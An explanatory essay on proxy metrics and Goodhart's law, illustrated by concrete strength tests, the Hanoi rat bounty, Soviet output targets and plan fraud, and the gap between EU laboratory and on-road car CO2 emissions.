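# Proxy metrics in engineering: how measurable targets diverge from the outcomes they stand for

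## What a proxy metric is and why planners need one

A proxy metric is a quantity that engineers, planners or algorithms measure in place of an outcome they cannot observe when they have to decide. For example, the client who pays for a concrete road bridge wants it to carry traffic safely for many decades. Nobody can check that on the day of the pour, so the contractor fills a few small cylinders with concrete from the same batch, and 28 days later a laboratory crushes them and records the load at which they break. If that load is high enough, the work continues. Because 28 days is a long time on a building site, engineers often crush a cylinder after seven days as well to predict the 28-day result.

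The *intended outcome* is what the planner, engineer or user wants, whether or not anyone can measure it. Here it is a bridge that lasts, and the crushing strength is the *proxy metric*, or *proxy*. The seven-day strength stands for the 28-day strength, which stands for a bridge that lasts. This is a *chain of proxies*, a series in which only the top measure stands directly for the intended outcome. *Optimisation pressure* is how hard people or algorithms search for ways to raise the proxy. A contractor who earns a bonus for every extra unit of seven-day strength searches much harder than one who only has to clear a minimum.

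Mixing calcium chloride into fresh concrete speeds up hardening and so raises its seven-day strength. It also promotes rust in the steel bars inside, which is why building codes restrict it in reinforced concrete. A contractor who used it to earn the bonus would get a better test result but build a less durable bridge.

The same substitution occurs outside construction. Soviet planners set output targets in tons, and developers of language models watch training loss, the prediction error that a learning algorithm lowers step by step. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) collects cases from government, business, machine learning, neuroscience and ecology, and argues that one mechanism underlies them all. In the paper's terms, a *regulator* pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting *agents* according to a proxy. The regulator is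 often a manager or a government, but it can also be a market or a population of peahens choosing mates by their tails.

### The information constraints

A planner could in principle ignore the proxy and reward the outcome, but an *information constraint* usually prevents this. An information constraint is a limit on what the planner can observe, communicate or compute in time. Five such constraints recur.

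The most obvious reason planners need a proxy metric is that outcomes can take too long to observe. A client won't know a bridge's service life until decades after paying the contractor, but has to decide about the next concrete pour this month.

Planners also use proxies because measuring the outcome itself can cost too much. In 1902 the French colonial government of Hanoi wanted fewer rats in the city because it feared plague. A continuous census of rats was not feasible, as John and colleagues point out, so officials paid for rat corpses. They switched to paying for tails when the heaps of corpses became a nuisance.

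Even with a perfect census, the officials could not have known whom to pay, because a fall in the rat population is the joint result of everyone's work. A catcher who did nothing could share the credit. Firms have the same problem with profit, which depends on thousands of decisions by people who never meet. When nobody can trace the outcome to one decision, the regulator needs to count something that can be credited to one person, such as a rat's tail or a signed contract.

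The economist Friedrich Hayek described a further constraint in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945). He argued that an economy relies heavily on knowledge of particular circumstances, such as which machine stands idle or which ship is about to sail half empty. The people on the spot have this knowledge, but it changes from day to day and is lost in statistics, because a statistician has to add together things that differ in place and quality. A head office that receives the figure "400 pumps repaired" can't tell which of those pumps anyone was waiting for. Hayek's answer was the price system, which passes on local knowledge in compressed form without anyone having to collect it centrally. A price is still a single number, though, and John and colleagues count it as a proxy.

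Learning algorithms also need proxies because they adjust a model in a very large number of small steps, and each step requires a number to show whether the change was an improvement. Developers cannot check at every step whether users are better off. In the University of Bonn interview *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), Oliver Braganza, a co-author of the proxy-failure paper, explained that developers usually write an objective function, which a computer can calculate for every input, and that this function is by definition a proxy for what people want from the system.

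John and colleagues sort the constraints into three broader groups: limits of legibility, limits of prediction and the need to choose. Most of the cases above are limits of legibility, because a regulator can reward only what it can observe. Limits of prediction matter because a perfect proxy would have to reflect every consequence of every action an agent might take, including actions in circumstances nobody has met yet. A sound proxy can therefore fail later even if nobody made a mistake in choosing it.

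Many proxies end up as a single number because people use them to choose between options. Choosing consistently between any two options requires ranking them (if A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C), and a ranking amounts to a score on one scale. An engineer with five good measurements of each pump in a catalogue still has to weigh those measurements against one another before buying a pump. John and colleagues concede that not every goal fits on such a scale. Better instruments can improve a proxy, but the decision still depends on a number that is not the outcome.

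### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Writers usually credit three people with observing that a proxy becomes less reliable when people are under pressure to improve it, and they often misattribute the quotations.

Campbell's law, which the American psychologist Donald Campbell formulated from 1969 onwards, holds that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more they will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the process it monitors. Campbell gave the example of achievement tests, which are useful indicators as long as teachers aim at general competence but lose that value when the scores become the aim. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, gives Campbell priority and treats the economist Charles Goodhart's later observation as an independent discovery.

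Goodhart's law was originally about monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks had begun to base policy on monetary aggregates, which measure the amount of money in the economy, because these had moved together with national income and hence with inflation. The law's original form was Goodhart's remark at a 1975 Reserve Bank of Australia conference that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes".

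*Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account that circulates without a byline but is evidently Goodhart's own, describes the sentence as a throwaway line based on limited observation. According to this account, each country tended to target the monetary aggregate that had shown the steadiest relationship with income, and the relationships for the targeted aggregates then broke down worst. The oil shock and inflation of those years could have upset any monetary relationship, so the comparison between targeted and untargeted aggregates matters more than the breakdown itself. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a 1986 Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports that in each of several developed economies, the aggregate that policy targeted behaved differently from the others.

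Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that the law concerns real regularities, not coincidences. These regularities depend on the institutions and policies in force while the data accumulated, and a new policy changes how people behave.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the sentence that most people quote under Goodhart's name: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was discussing examination results in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), her paper on the auditing of British universities. McIntyre (2000) notes that Strathern was following Keith Hoskin, whose 1996 chapter on accountability has nearly the same wording. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but more absolute, since he wrote that relationships *tend* to collapse. Neither Strathern nor Goodhart wrote that the outcome itself gets worse, which is a separate claim that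 needs its own evidence.

### Four mechanisms

Goodhart's remark describes an effect but not its cause. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four causes. In the paper's model, a regulator cares about a goal G(*s*), which depends on the state *s* of a system. The regulator cannot act on the goal directly, so it uses a metric M(*s*) and keeps only the states where M(*s*) is at least some threshold *c*. Raising *c* is the simplest form of optimisation pressure.

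*Regressional* Goodhart comes from measurement noise alone. Let M = G + ε, where ε is a normally distributed error. Anyone who selects for high M selects for high G and also for a lucky ε. Suppose an engineer tests many concrete mixes whose true strengths average 40 megapascals with a standard deviation of 3, and suppose the test adds an error that also has a standard deviation of 3. If the true strengths follow a normal distribution as well, half of the variance in the readings is error, and the expected true strength of a mix that reads M is

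40 + ½ (M − 40).

A mix that reads 49 will on average have a strength of 44.5. The engineer was right to prefer that mix but mistook the reading for its actual strength. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable for any inexact metric. It may also explain part of Goodhart's own case. If a central bank picked a monetary aggregate for its unusually steady record, the aggregate was likely to look less steady afterwards, whatever the bank did with it.

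*Extremal* Goodhart arises when selection pushes a system into a range where the usual relationship between proxy and outcome no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge. The gauge may read too low above the wind speed it was designed for, so the link between measured wind and damage that engineers learned in ordinary weather fails in a severe storm. In other cases the true relationship is the same everywhere, but the engineer's model of it is too simple. A straight line can fit a gentle curve very well over the tested range but poorly at the extreme values that selection favors.

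*Causal* Goodhart requires an intervention by the regulator. A developer who maps wind speeds and fills the windiest valley with turbines may find less wind there than the map showed, because the turbines slow the air. This can happen even if the map was accurate before construction, and Manheim and Garrabrant stress that it can happen without any uncertainty or misunderstanding on the regulator's part.

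People often misunderstand what causes what. Warming a thermostat's sensor with a lamp raises the reading but leaves the room cold. Steele imagines a government that correctly notices that births follow wedding ring sales by about a year, and restricts those sales to slow population growth. Couples then marry without rings or have children without marrying.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with aims of its own. A contractor who knows which lorry the inspector will sample can put the good concrete in that lorry. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In one, the agent had different aims all along and exploits the regulator's choice of metric. In the other, the regulator's own reward has turned the agent towards the metric. They call this second case a cobra effect, after a supposed bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed the snakes. That story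 may not be true, but a similar one from Hanoi is better documented. Residents there delivered thousands of rat tails, officials began to notice live rats without tails, and some people set up rat farms. John and colleagues describe a milder case at the American manufacturer Lincoln Electric, where typists paid by the keystroke apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key.

Only adversarial Goodhart requires someone to game the measure. Regressional and extremal Goodhart arise from selection alone, so an honest engineer or a program that ranks designs by score will run into both. Causal Goodhart requires someone or something to act on the world, but it doesn't require bad faith.

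John and colleagues group the types of Goodhart failure differently. They see extremal Goodhart as arguably the regressional kind extended to nonlinear relationships. They also treat causal and adversarial Goodhart as functionally equivalent, because in both cases an action changes the link between proxy and goal, and the result is much the same whether the regulator or a rewarded agent takes that action. This simplification is reasonable for a general theory, but the finer division is more useful to an engineer choosing a remedy. Surprise inspections can catch the contractor with the special lorry, but they don't help with a mix that came out best by luck, which needs to be tested again.

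### Less help, no help, harm

The same mechanism can do different amounts of damage. As people push a proxy upwards, the intended outcome can keep improving by less than the proxy suggests, as with the concrete mix that reads 49 and has an expected strength of 44.5. The outcome can also stop responding, as with the lamp beside the thermostat. Or it can get worse, as it can when calcium chloride is used in a bridge, and as it did under the bounty in Hanoi, where the rat population surged after the programme ended and people released their now worthless rats. In the strict sense, *proxy failure* means only this last case, in which raising the proxy further makes the intended outcome worse. There are theorems about which mathematical conditions guarantee it.

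It is impossible to tell from a broken correlation alone which of these has happened. Manheim and Garrabrant describe a teacher whose pupils take two tests with correlated scores. If the teacher trains general test-taking skill, pupils no longer differ much in a skill that affects both scores, so the correlation is likely to fall. Each score then becomes a worse predictor of the other, though the pupils may be no worse off. The reverse is also possible, since cylinder strength could still distinguish good contractors from bad ones while every contractor's work got worse. Finding out whether a proxy has begun to do harm requires checking the outcome at least occasionally, even when that is expensive.

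John and colleagues use "proxy failure" more loosely, for any divergence between proxy and goal, and much of their argument is that the divergence is often only partial. In their account, pressure toward divergence arises when feedback based on the proxy has consequences for the agents and the system is complex enough to contain ways of raising the proxy without advancing the goal.

The bridge illustrates the second condition. Better mixing makes the cylinders stronger and the bridge last longer. Curing the cylinders with special care improves only the test result. Keeping the slab damp while it hardens and burying the steel deep enough make the bridge last longer but don't affect the cylinders. A bonus for cylinder strength draws effort towards the cylinders and, on a busy site, away from the slab. John and colleagues add that actions which serve only the proxy often seem to take fewer of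 the agent's resources. They also suggest that more complex systems contain more such actions, but present this as a hypothesis that still needs rigorous testing.

Pressure to score well on a proxy does not always make it useless. Some proxies are hard to fake because they have such a direct causal link to the outcome; parking loaded lorries on a finished bridge is nearly such a test. Others remain informative even when scores inflate. If every pupil's grades rise and universities raise their entry requirements to match, the applicants may still rank in the same order. A regulator can sometimes accept a noisier proxy, especially where a more accurate one would be expensive.

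The argument is most developed for firms, where proxies form a chain. Management wants profit, so it rewards the sales department for revenue. The department rewards its staff for the number of telephone calls they make, so the staff keep their calls short to fit in more. They make more calls, but revenue falls. A firm that lets this go far enough goes bankrupt, so managers at every level have a reason to correct the measure below them. John and colleagues call this a proxy cascade, in which competition at the top of the chain limits how far the lower measures can drift.

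The cascade plausibly explains why firms with silly targets do not all collapse, but it does not ensure that bad targets are corrected quickly. The American bank Wells Fargo rewarded cross-selling so heavily that staff opened accounts for customers without their knowledge, and market discipline did not prevent this. John and colleagues allow that such failures may be visible inside firms because markets have not yet had time to correct them. The protection is also only as good as the top measure. Profit is itself a proxy for welfare, as Braganza says in the University of Bonn interview, and a polluting firm can be in excellent financial health.

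A gentler remedy than bankruptcy is for firms to reward the proxy less. In economists' models of incentive contracts, the best reward for a measure is weaker when employees can distort it, and John and colleagues cite this as a reason why so many firms pay fixed wages. Firms can also combine proxies that cover different aspects of the goal, so that workers cannot easily raise one by neglecting what another measures. Braganza thinks this is almost always useful, but people find ways around the new measures too, regulators add more, and the staff who administer them take up a growing share of the budget.

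Proxy metrics work best where someone above the regulator loses money when a measure drifts from the outcome it stands for. John and colleagues expect proxy failure to matter more in economies without market selection, such as the Soviet planned economy.

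## Soviet output targets set in tons and roubles

From the end of the 1920s, the Soviet Union ran its economy under a plan that had the force of law. The Politburo, the committee at the head of the Communist Party, chose the priorities. Planners turned these into quotas for ministries and regions, which divided them among factories, farms and offices. Quotas in industry, construction and transport were usually set in roubles at fixed prices, while those for food and timber were set in units of weight or volume (Harrison, 2010, *Forging Success*). For most officials and managers, pay and reputation depended on the ratio of actual to planned output.

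The Soviet leadership wanted useful goods, such as steel in the shapes builders needed and tractors that ran, but it could not order each item individually. When Nikita Khrushchev reorganised industry in the late 1950s, Time magazine counted more than 200,000 state enterprises, with another 100,000 under construction. The managers of a pipe works might know that their customers were short of one diameter and had plenty of another. Hayek argued that this kind of dispersed knowledge is lost when statisticians aggregate data. The works reported its output in tons, the ministry added this to the tonnage from other works, and the next target was also in tons.

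Measuring output in tons also made the planners' calculations easier. In the early 1930s they adopted weight as the unit for the whole glass industry, from window panes to tumblers, although people who bought windows cared about area. *The Product Mix* (Nutter, Borenstein and Kaufman, 1962) quotes the economist Gregory Grossman's explanation that factories already weighed their raw materials and raw glass, so planners could easily calculate how much material a plant needed and how much of its capacity it was using.

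A director whose factory missed its monthly plan by one percentage point lost a bonus worth 20 to 50 per cent of basic salary, and in some cases as much as 200 per cent. Harrison takes these figures from Joseph Berliner's 1957 study of Soviet managers. The rest of the management team shared in the gains, so they lost out too when the factory fell short. Going from 99 to 100 per cent of the plan was worth far more than going from 90 to 99, and a director close to the target at the end of the month would look hard for anything that added to the total.

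### What tons left out

In July 1955 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, told the party's Central Committee that the ministry in charge of iron and steel had exceeded its 1954 plan for rolled metal but fallen short on several products its customers needed. Rolled metal is metal pressed between rollers into beams, sheet, wire and other shapes. Nutter and colleagues reprint the figures. The last row below is calculated from the others by subtraction.

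| Rolled metal, 1954 | Difference from plan (tons) |
|---|---|
| All products together | +173,000 |
| Special large and small sections | −155,000 |
| Wire | −85,000 |
| Wheels | −25,000 |
| Everything else | +438,000 |

The ministry missed its quotas for these three products by 265,000 tons and made up for it with 438,000 tons of unplanned metal. Bulganin said that the special sections were in short supply. A builder who needed one could do little with an extra beam, but a ton of either counted the same toward the ministry's total.

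Bulganin's figures don't show why the mix drifted. The mills may have preferred products that yielded more tons per hour of work, or they may have lacked the equipment for the special sections. He also found that the ministry for electrical equipment beat its overall plan but fell well short on large motors, power transformers and turbine generators, and that the machine tool ministry did the same with its heavier and more important machines. This makes a local shortage of equipment less likely to be the whole explanation.

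The British economist Alec Nove described how tonnage targets made Soviet sheet steel too heavy. Customers asked for thin sheet, but a mill that accepted their orders risked missing its tonnage target. Nove reported that paper was too thick for a similar reason, and that lorries made pointless journeys because their plans were set in ton-kilometres, the weight carried multiplied by the distance. He called his examples semi-anecdotal.

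Glass is better documented because the planners changed the unit. When targets were set in tons, factories made the thickest and heaviest glass they could. This used up scarce alkali and helped cause an acute glass shortage, though Grossman notes that trouble with a new manufacturing process also made the panes thick. In April 1934 the government switched the targets for window glass to square metres and those for glassware to number of pieces. Window glass then apparently became thinner, until the average pane was about 2 millimetres thick, compared with roughly 2.7 in the United States. Later, 30 to 35 per cent of the flat glass sent to building sites seems to have arrived broken, partly because it was so thin and partly because of careless handling.

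Khrushchev gave the best-known example in a speech to the Central Committee on 29 June 1959, which the Georgian party newspaper Zaria Vostoka (1959) printed three days later. He said factories had been making chandeliers to be heavy instead of beautiful because the state valued their output by the ton, and he asked who needed such a plan. He pointed out that a factory that beat its target also used more copper, when iron or wood would often have done. He also complained that, for the same reason, the beds of machine tools, the heavy frames that carry the moving parts, weighed twice as much as they needed to.

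In the best-known story, a factory with a target for the number of nails makes only tiny ones, so the planners switch to weight, and it then makes a few enormous ones. The enormous nail comes from a cartoon in the Soviet satirical magazine *Krokodil*. Several accounts date the cartoon to 1954. It shows a single nail so large that it takes a crane to lift it. A worker asks who needs it, and the boss replies that this doesn't matter because the factory has fulfilled its plan at a stroke. The cartoon is satire and does not record a real factory.

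In 1957 *Newsweek* reported a more modest version as fact, in which a factory in Kuibyshev made only small nails when its quota was set by number and only large ones when it was set by weight. This may have happened, or it may be the joke retold. Khrushchev did mention nails in his 1959 speech, but he was complaining that smiths on collective farms had to make their own for horseshoes.

### How far to trust the complaints

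Much of this evidence comes from leaders' speeches and newspaper articles, which do not cover a random sample of Soviet industry. Nove warned in 1956 that anyone could collect such complaints into a picture "comforting for the complacent but fundamentally inaccurate". The authorities used publicity selectively, so a burst of criticism might mean that they wanted to improve an industry or discredit its minister. Western firms, meanwhile, kept their own failures private. Nove also thought that half-trained workers and a constant shortage of goods explained much of the bad workmanship, and that quality depended heavily on an industry's priority. He did not take the hotel door handles that came off in his hand as evidence that Soviet locomotives were defective.

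Nutter and colleagues accept most of this but find the warning too strong. They point out that complaints about many products clustered in periods when industry was struggling to meet its quantity targets, such as late 1956 and early 1957, and that campaigns against particular industries would not explain this. But a general campaign might, and Bulganin's 1955 speech had set the tone for one, so the clustering supports their argument but does not settle it.

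Measuring Soviet output in tons hid changes in quality. Before the revolution, factory-made soap was about 85 per cent fatty acid, its useful ingredient. By 1930 manufacturers had added so much cheap filler that the figure was about 40 per cent, so a ton of soap contained less than half as much fatty acid as before. Soviet statisticians later corrected for this by converting output to a standard strength. For cement, tonnage understated growth. Output of the better grades grew faster than that of the poorer ones between 1928 and 1937, and a total weighted by price rose 25 per cent more than the tonnage did.

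These figures show that measuring output in tons could mislead in either direction. Targets may not have caused every decline in quality, since a shortage of fats would have weakened the soap under any system of planning. But Gleb Krzhizhanovsky, who headed the State Planning Commission at the end of the 1920s, admitted that "the quantitative needs of production often compel us to ignore quality".

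Soviet industry could make good products when the leadership cared enough about them. Nutter and colleagues tell of a Western military attaché who admired the guns and crews of a Soviet anti-aircraft battery during an air raid, then broke a dozen matches trying to light his pipe. They conclude that quality suffered most in consumer goods, building materials and chemicals, and improved markedly in metals, machinery and munitions. Even so, Bulganin's example came from steel, a favoured industry. A mill could get better equipment because of its high priority and still have a reason to roll the wrong shapes.

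### Changing the measure

Targets in roubles also distorted production, although they should have been an improvement, because prices make it possible to add chairs to tables and to count a fine chair for more than a crude one. In the same speech, Khrushchev said that a furniture factory with a plan in roubles did better to make one massive armchair than many simple chairs, since the armchair was heavier and therefore more expensive. Customers were looking for foreign furniture instead. He said that everybody understood the problem and talked about it, yet factories kept making the armchairs.

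The usual rouble measure was gross output, the full price of everything a factory made, including the materials it had bought. Suppose a clothing factory puts 20 roubles' worth of work into every coat. Each coat adds 50 roubles to gross output if the cloth costs 30 roubles, and 100 if the cloth costs 80. The factory can therefore double its gross output without doing any more work, which gives its manager an incentive to choose expensive materials.

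Gross output also counted the same material several times. A spinning mill might sell yarn for 30 roubles to a weaving mill, which sells the cloth for 50 to a clothing factory, which sells the coat for 70. The three enterprises would together report 150 roubles of output, although the only finished product is a coat worth 70. If they merged, they would report 70. Officials could therefore make the industry look bigger by sending goods through more enterprises.

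The government tried to correct this with a reform in 1965 that made sales and profit the main measures, so that factories could no longer count goods that nobody had taken. The reform helped less than it would have in a market, because customers facing shortages accepted what they could get, and planners still set the prices on which profit depended. A 1979 decree promoted net output, which counts only the value a factory adds to the materials it buys. Planners calculated net output with a fixed allowance for each product, which gave factories a reason to favour products with a generous allowance for labour.

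Managers could also meet productivity targets by understating their inputs, because a ratio rises when its denominator shrinks. Harrison found a cotton farm in Uzbekistan that reported a higher yield per hectare by planting land it had not declared. A textile factory near Vladimir met its plan with machines it was not supposed to have. Both produced real output but overstated their efficiency.

Some problems arose whether the target was set in tons, roubles or machines. According to Khrushchev, a factory in Saratov kept producing an old gear-cutting machine even though engineers had designed automated models in 1955 that were 50 per cent more productive. Its production line was running smoothly, and the factory would have had to reset it for a new machine. The regional economic council paid the factory's staff several hundred thousand roubles in bonuses for beating the plan, including 21,000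 for the director, and the safest way to earn those bonuses was to keep making the same product.

### The ratchet

Planners did not know how much a factory could produce, so they based its targets on past output. A director who beat this year's target could therefore expect a higher one next year. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

A simple calculation shows how strong it can be. Suppose a director earns *b* roubles for every ton above the target, and planners raise all later targets by a share *λ* of any excess. One extra ton earns *b* roubles now. If output then returns to its usual level, the higher target costs the director *λb* roubles in every later year. Someone who discounts the future at a yearly rate *r* values that stream of losses at *λb*/*r* today, so the extra ton is worth

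*b* (1 − *λ*/*r*).

If planners add half of any excess to later targets, producing an extra ton benefits only a director who discounts the future at more than 50 per cent a year. A director who expects to change jobs soon might discount it that heavily. One who plans to stay does better to stop at the target and hide the factory's spare capacity.

Harrison, citing Martin Weitzman's 1980 paper on the ratchet, also concludes that managers can be expected to report exactly 100 per cent of the plan. He tests this on managers who made up their results. Sixteen of the fraud cases in his archive sample give the figure that the manager claimed. The lowest was 100 per cent and the median was 100.9, even though the state paid generously for exceeding the plan. These managers could have written down any number, so limits on production cannot explain their restraint. However, a modest lie is also less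 likely to attract an inspector, and sixteen cases are not enough to separate that motive from the ratchet.

The ratchet made the planners' information worse over time. Planners set each year's target from the previous year's report, and managers knew this when they decided what to produce and report. Managers also bargained for a low quota before the year began and hoarded materials, equipment and workers in case supplies failed. They had to hide these reserves, partly because holding them was illegal and partly because planners who heard of them would have demanded their use.

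### False reports

A manager who could not reach the target could also falsely report the missing output. Such additions, called *pripiski* in Russian, were a crime under Soviet law. Managers usually needed help with them, because a customer expecting a delivery would notice that it had not come.

Before the archives opened, historians relied mainly on the Soviet press and on interviews with emigrants, who agreed that small lies were everywhere and large ones rare. Harrison used two sets of internal records. In July 1946 a secret decree ordered the courts to stop treating false plan reports leniently, and 160 trials followed between October 1946 and June 1947. Summaries of 59 of these trials survive in reports to Moscow and form the first set. The second comes from the party's control commission, which investigated misconduct by members. Its files contain 101 complaints of plan fraud from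 1943 to 1962, of which investigators upheld 88.

In the records that include a proportion, the fraud averaged 25 per cent of the plan in the trials and 22 per cent in the party investigations. The average loss to the state was almost 125,000 roubles in the trials and nearly 1.7 million in the party investigations, when a public employee earned between about 570 and 1,000 roubles a month.

These averages cover only frauds that somebody noticed, complained about and persuaded an official to write up, so they do not describe the typical false report. Harrison thinks minor frauds outnumbered the reported ones by a hundred to one or more. That is a rough guess, since it depends partly on a ratio of minor to serious misconduct from surveys of scientists. The emigrants' accounts point in the same direction.

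Some managers met a month's target on paper by counting output from the following month. On 31 August 1943 a tank factory in Cheliabinsk reported that it had met its August plan, but it did not complete the plan until 15 September. This left it further behind, and at the end of September it still had 44 per cent of that month's plan to do. The provincial party secretary told the director to catch up quietly. On 2 October the factory reported 100.3 per cent for September, and it then won third prize in a national competition. Its workers knew they had not earned the prize and began to grumble, which is probably how the fraud came out.

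Others passed off unfinished work as finished. In the last days of 1960, the leaders of the same city accepted 36 blocks of flats that lacked floors, plaster, water and heating, and in some cases roofs. They had done this before. The city executive had shared out a bonus of a million roubles for 1959, and repairs to the housing added that year cost 11 million.

In the countryside, buyers and sellers falsified deliveries together. In November 1960, officials in Ovruch, in western Ukraine, gave collective farms receipts for 2,000 tons of potatoes that the farms had not delivered. The state paid 340 roubles a ton, or 680,000 roubles, on the understanding that the potatoes would follow in spring, but by then there were none left. The farms had to "buy back" the missing potatoes at the retail price of 700 roubles a ton, or 1.4 million in total. They lost 720,000 roubles, and the towns in eastern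 Ukraine that were expecting the potatoes did not get them.

On paper, the farms in Ovruch had met their delivery plan, and the purchasing office had bought and sold 2,000 tons at the planned margin. An official in Moscow who compared the two sets of accounts would have found that they matched. Checking one proxy against another does not reveal false reports when the people responsible for both have coordinated them.

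Punishment for false reporting was severe during campaigns and light otherwise. Prosecutors charged 249 people between October 1946 and January 1947, and the courts convicted 242 of them and sentenced four to death. The party's investigators settled four out of five cases with a transfer or a lighter penalty, and the penalties bore no measurable relation to the size of the fraud. Harrison suggests that experienced managers were too scarce to lose, and that a false report could suit everyone when the leadership would otherwise have had to admit that the plan had been impossible.

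Nove argued in 1956 that false reports need not distort the growth figures, because managers had no reason to cheat more in one year than in another. The party files are evidence against this. Cases peaked during the war, in the last full year of Stalin's rule and in 1960, and the average fraud was larger in years with more cases. If investigators had only been looking harder in those years, they would have found smaller offences, so Harrison interprets the peaks as real increases in fraud. With fewer than five cases a year on average, the pattern is suggestive at best.

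Bonuses can tempt managers to falsify accounts outside the Soviet system too. Harrison cites a 2009 PricewaterhouseCoopers survey of firms in more than 50 countries. Among firms whose senior executives had no performance-related pay, 6.6 per cent had experienced accounting fraud, compared with 15.5 per cent of firms where it made up more than half of their pay. Firms that pay large bonuses may differ in other ways, but the result is consistent with the Soviet cases.

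### The Riazan meat campaign

The 1960 peak coincided with the only case of plan fraud that became a national scandal. In December 1958 Khrushchev launched a campaign to match the United States in meat consumption per head by 1965, which required deliveries to rise from 8 million tons a year to more than 20 million. Aleksei Larionov, the party secretary of Riazan, a rural province south-east of Moscow, made ambitious promises. Khrushchev endorsed them in public, and other provinces followed with promises of their own.

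The first reports showed astonishing increases. Some of the meat was real, because farms slaughtered huge numbers of animals, including horses. Officials also counted future deliveries as already made, and they bought meat from other provinces and delivered it to the state again. One province could fill its quota this way, but once many were doing it, the same meat passed between them and was counted each time.

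The farms lost money on this, because they bought meat at the retail price and sold it to the state for less. Harrison quotes the historian Oleg Khlevniuk's figures for October 1960, when the collective farms of Riazan had 2.6 million roubles in the bank and debts of 350 million. Many farms could no longer pay their members, who stopped coming to work. The shops still had no meat, and in January 1961 the affair became public. Larionov shot himself. In May the government introduced prison sentences of up to three years for false accounting. When the party removed Khrushchev in 1964, the Riazan affair was among the charges against him.

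The slaughter was a proxy failure in the strict sense, because killing an animal early added to that year's deliveries but left less meat for later years. The harder officials pushed to raise deliveries, the more they damaged the meat supply that the figure stood for. Fictional deliveries ruined the farms' finances but left the animals alive. Harrison argues that Larionov's lies left consumers better off in the long run, because he could have met more of his target honestly only by slaughtering more of the herd.

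## Laboratory tests as a stand-in for what cars emit on the road

The European Union wants new cars to emit less carbon dioxide (CO2) on the road, but it judges manufacturers by a laboratory test. A national authority has to approve each model before it can be sold, as EUbusiness explains, so no customer has driven the car by then. Records of real driving would also be hard to compare between cars, because the same car burns more fuel in cold weather, with a roof box, or with an impatient driver.

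In the laboratory, a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds while the car's wheels turn on rollers. According to *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019), cars are tested indoors because another laboratory can repeat the test and get nearly the same result. The proxy is the CO2 the car emits per kilometre on this test, and the intended outcome is lower emissions in ordinary driving.

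The pressure on manufacturers to lower their cars' official emissions rose sharply in 2009, when the EU replaced voluntary commitments with binding targets for the average official emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. A manufacturer that misses its target pays €95 per excess gram for each car it registered that year. In *Good on Paper*, the blogger LeRaffl (2026) calculates that a company that sells a million cars and misses by 5 grams would owe €475 million.

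### The New European Driving Cycle

Until 2017, manufacturers tested cars on the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), which dates from the 1980s. In this test, a car covers 11 kilometres in 20 minutes, accelerates gently, reaches 120 km/h once and stands still for nearly a quarter of the time. An earlier edition of *From laboratory to road* (Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues, 2015) points out that the cycle was not developed to measure fuel consumption or CO2.

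A car on rollers meets no wind, so the laboratory has to make the rollers harder to turn. To find out how much resistance to add, the manufacturer accelerates the car to about 120 km/h on a test track, shifts into neutral and records how it slows down. The further it coasts, the less resistance the laboratory applies. Manufacturers could choose tyres, a track and weather that reduced resistance. Tyres that roll easily in the test lower the model's official emissions figure, even if customers' cars are sold with different ones. When independent organisations repeated these measurements, they found more resistance than the manufacturers had reported.

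The laboratory rules were loose too. A manufacturer could start the test with a full battery, so the engine used less fuel charging it. It could also fit pre-production parts and use the tolerances allowed for instruments. The air conditioning stayed off. Stop-start systems, which switch the engine off when the car is stationary, saved more fuel in the test than in everyday driving because the car stood still for so much of the cycle.

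Tietge, Zacharof and colleagues attribute about a quarter of the 2014 difference between laboratory and road emissions to the track measurements and more than half to the test on the rollers. Stop-start and similar technologies account for about a tenth, and equipment such as air conditioning for another tenth. These shares are expert estimates, and a later calculation put the share from the track measurements at more than a third.

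### How the gap grew

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), the research organisation behind these reports, has tracked the difference since 2012. It defines the gap as

(road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions.

The longest series comes from Spritmonitor.de, a German website where drivers log their fuel and mileage. The 2019 report combined these logs with 14 other sources, including fuel cards, leasing companies and magazine tests, to cover about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. The table leaves out plug-in hybrids from 2018 onwards. WLTP is the test that replaced the NEDC.

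| Year of car | Test | Spritmonitor.de | All sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | NEDC | 7% | 8% |
| 2010 | NEDC | 21% | – |
| 2011 | NEDC | 24% | – |
| 2014 | NEDC | 37% | 40% |
| 2016 | NEDC | 37% | 40% |
| 2017 | NEDC | 37% | 39% |
| 2018 | NEDC | 30% | – |
| 2018 | WLTP | 8% | – |
| 2023 | WLTP | 12% | – |

The rows come from different editions, and the ICCT has changed its method over time. The newest edition, *On the way to 'real-world' CO2 values?* (Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff, 2026), puts the 2001 gap at 4 per cent instead of 7. A difference of a few points between two rows may therefore mean little, but a rise from under 10 per cent to nearly 40 is far too large to come from changes in the method.

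People who log their fuel may not be typical drivers, but the results agree with a German household survey designed to represent the population, and a constant bias would not produce a rising trend. The rise is not simply due to more aggressive driving, since even drivers who described their style as economical emitted 29 per cent more than the official figure in 2014. Part of the rise occurred because official figures fell, which makes the same excess a larger percentage, but a constant excess of 15 g/km would have raised the gap only from 8 to 12 per cent.

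The timing suggests that optimisation pressure caused the gap to grow. The gap grew faster after 2007 and tended to jump when a manufacturer launched a new generation of a model. It stopped growing after 2015, when manufacturers had already met one target and had several years until the next. Tietge, Díaz and colleagues give this as one explanation for the plateau, along with closer public scrutiny, falling diesel sales and the possibility that manufacturers had run out of flexibilities to exploit.

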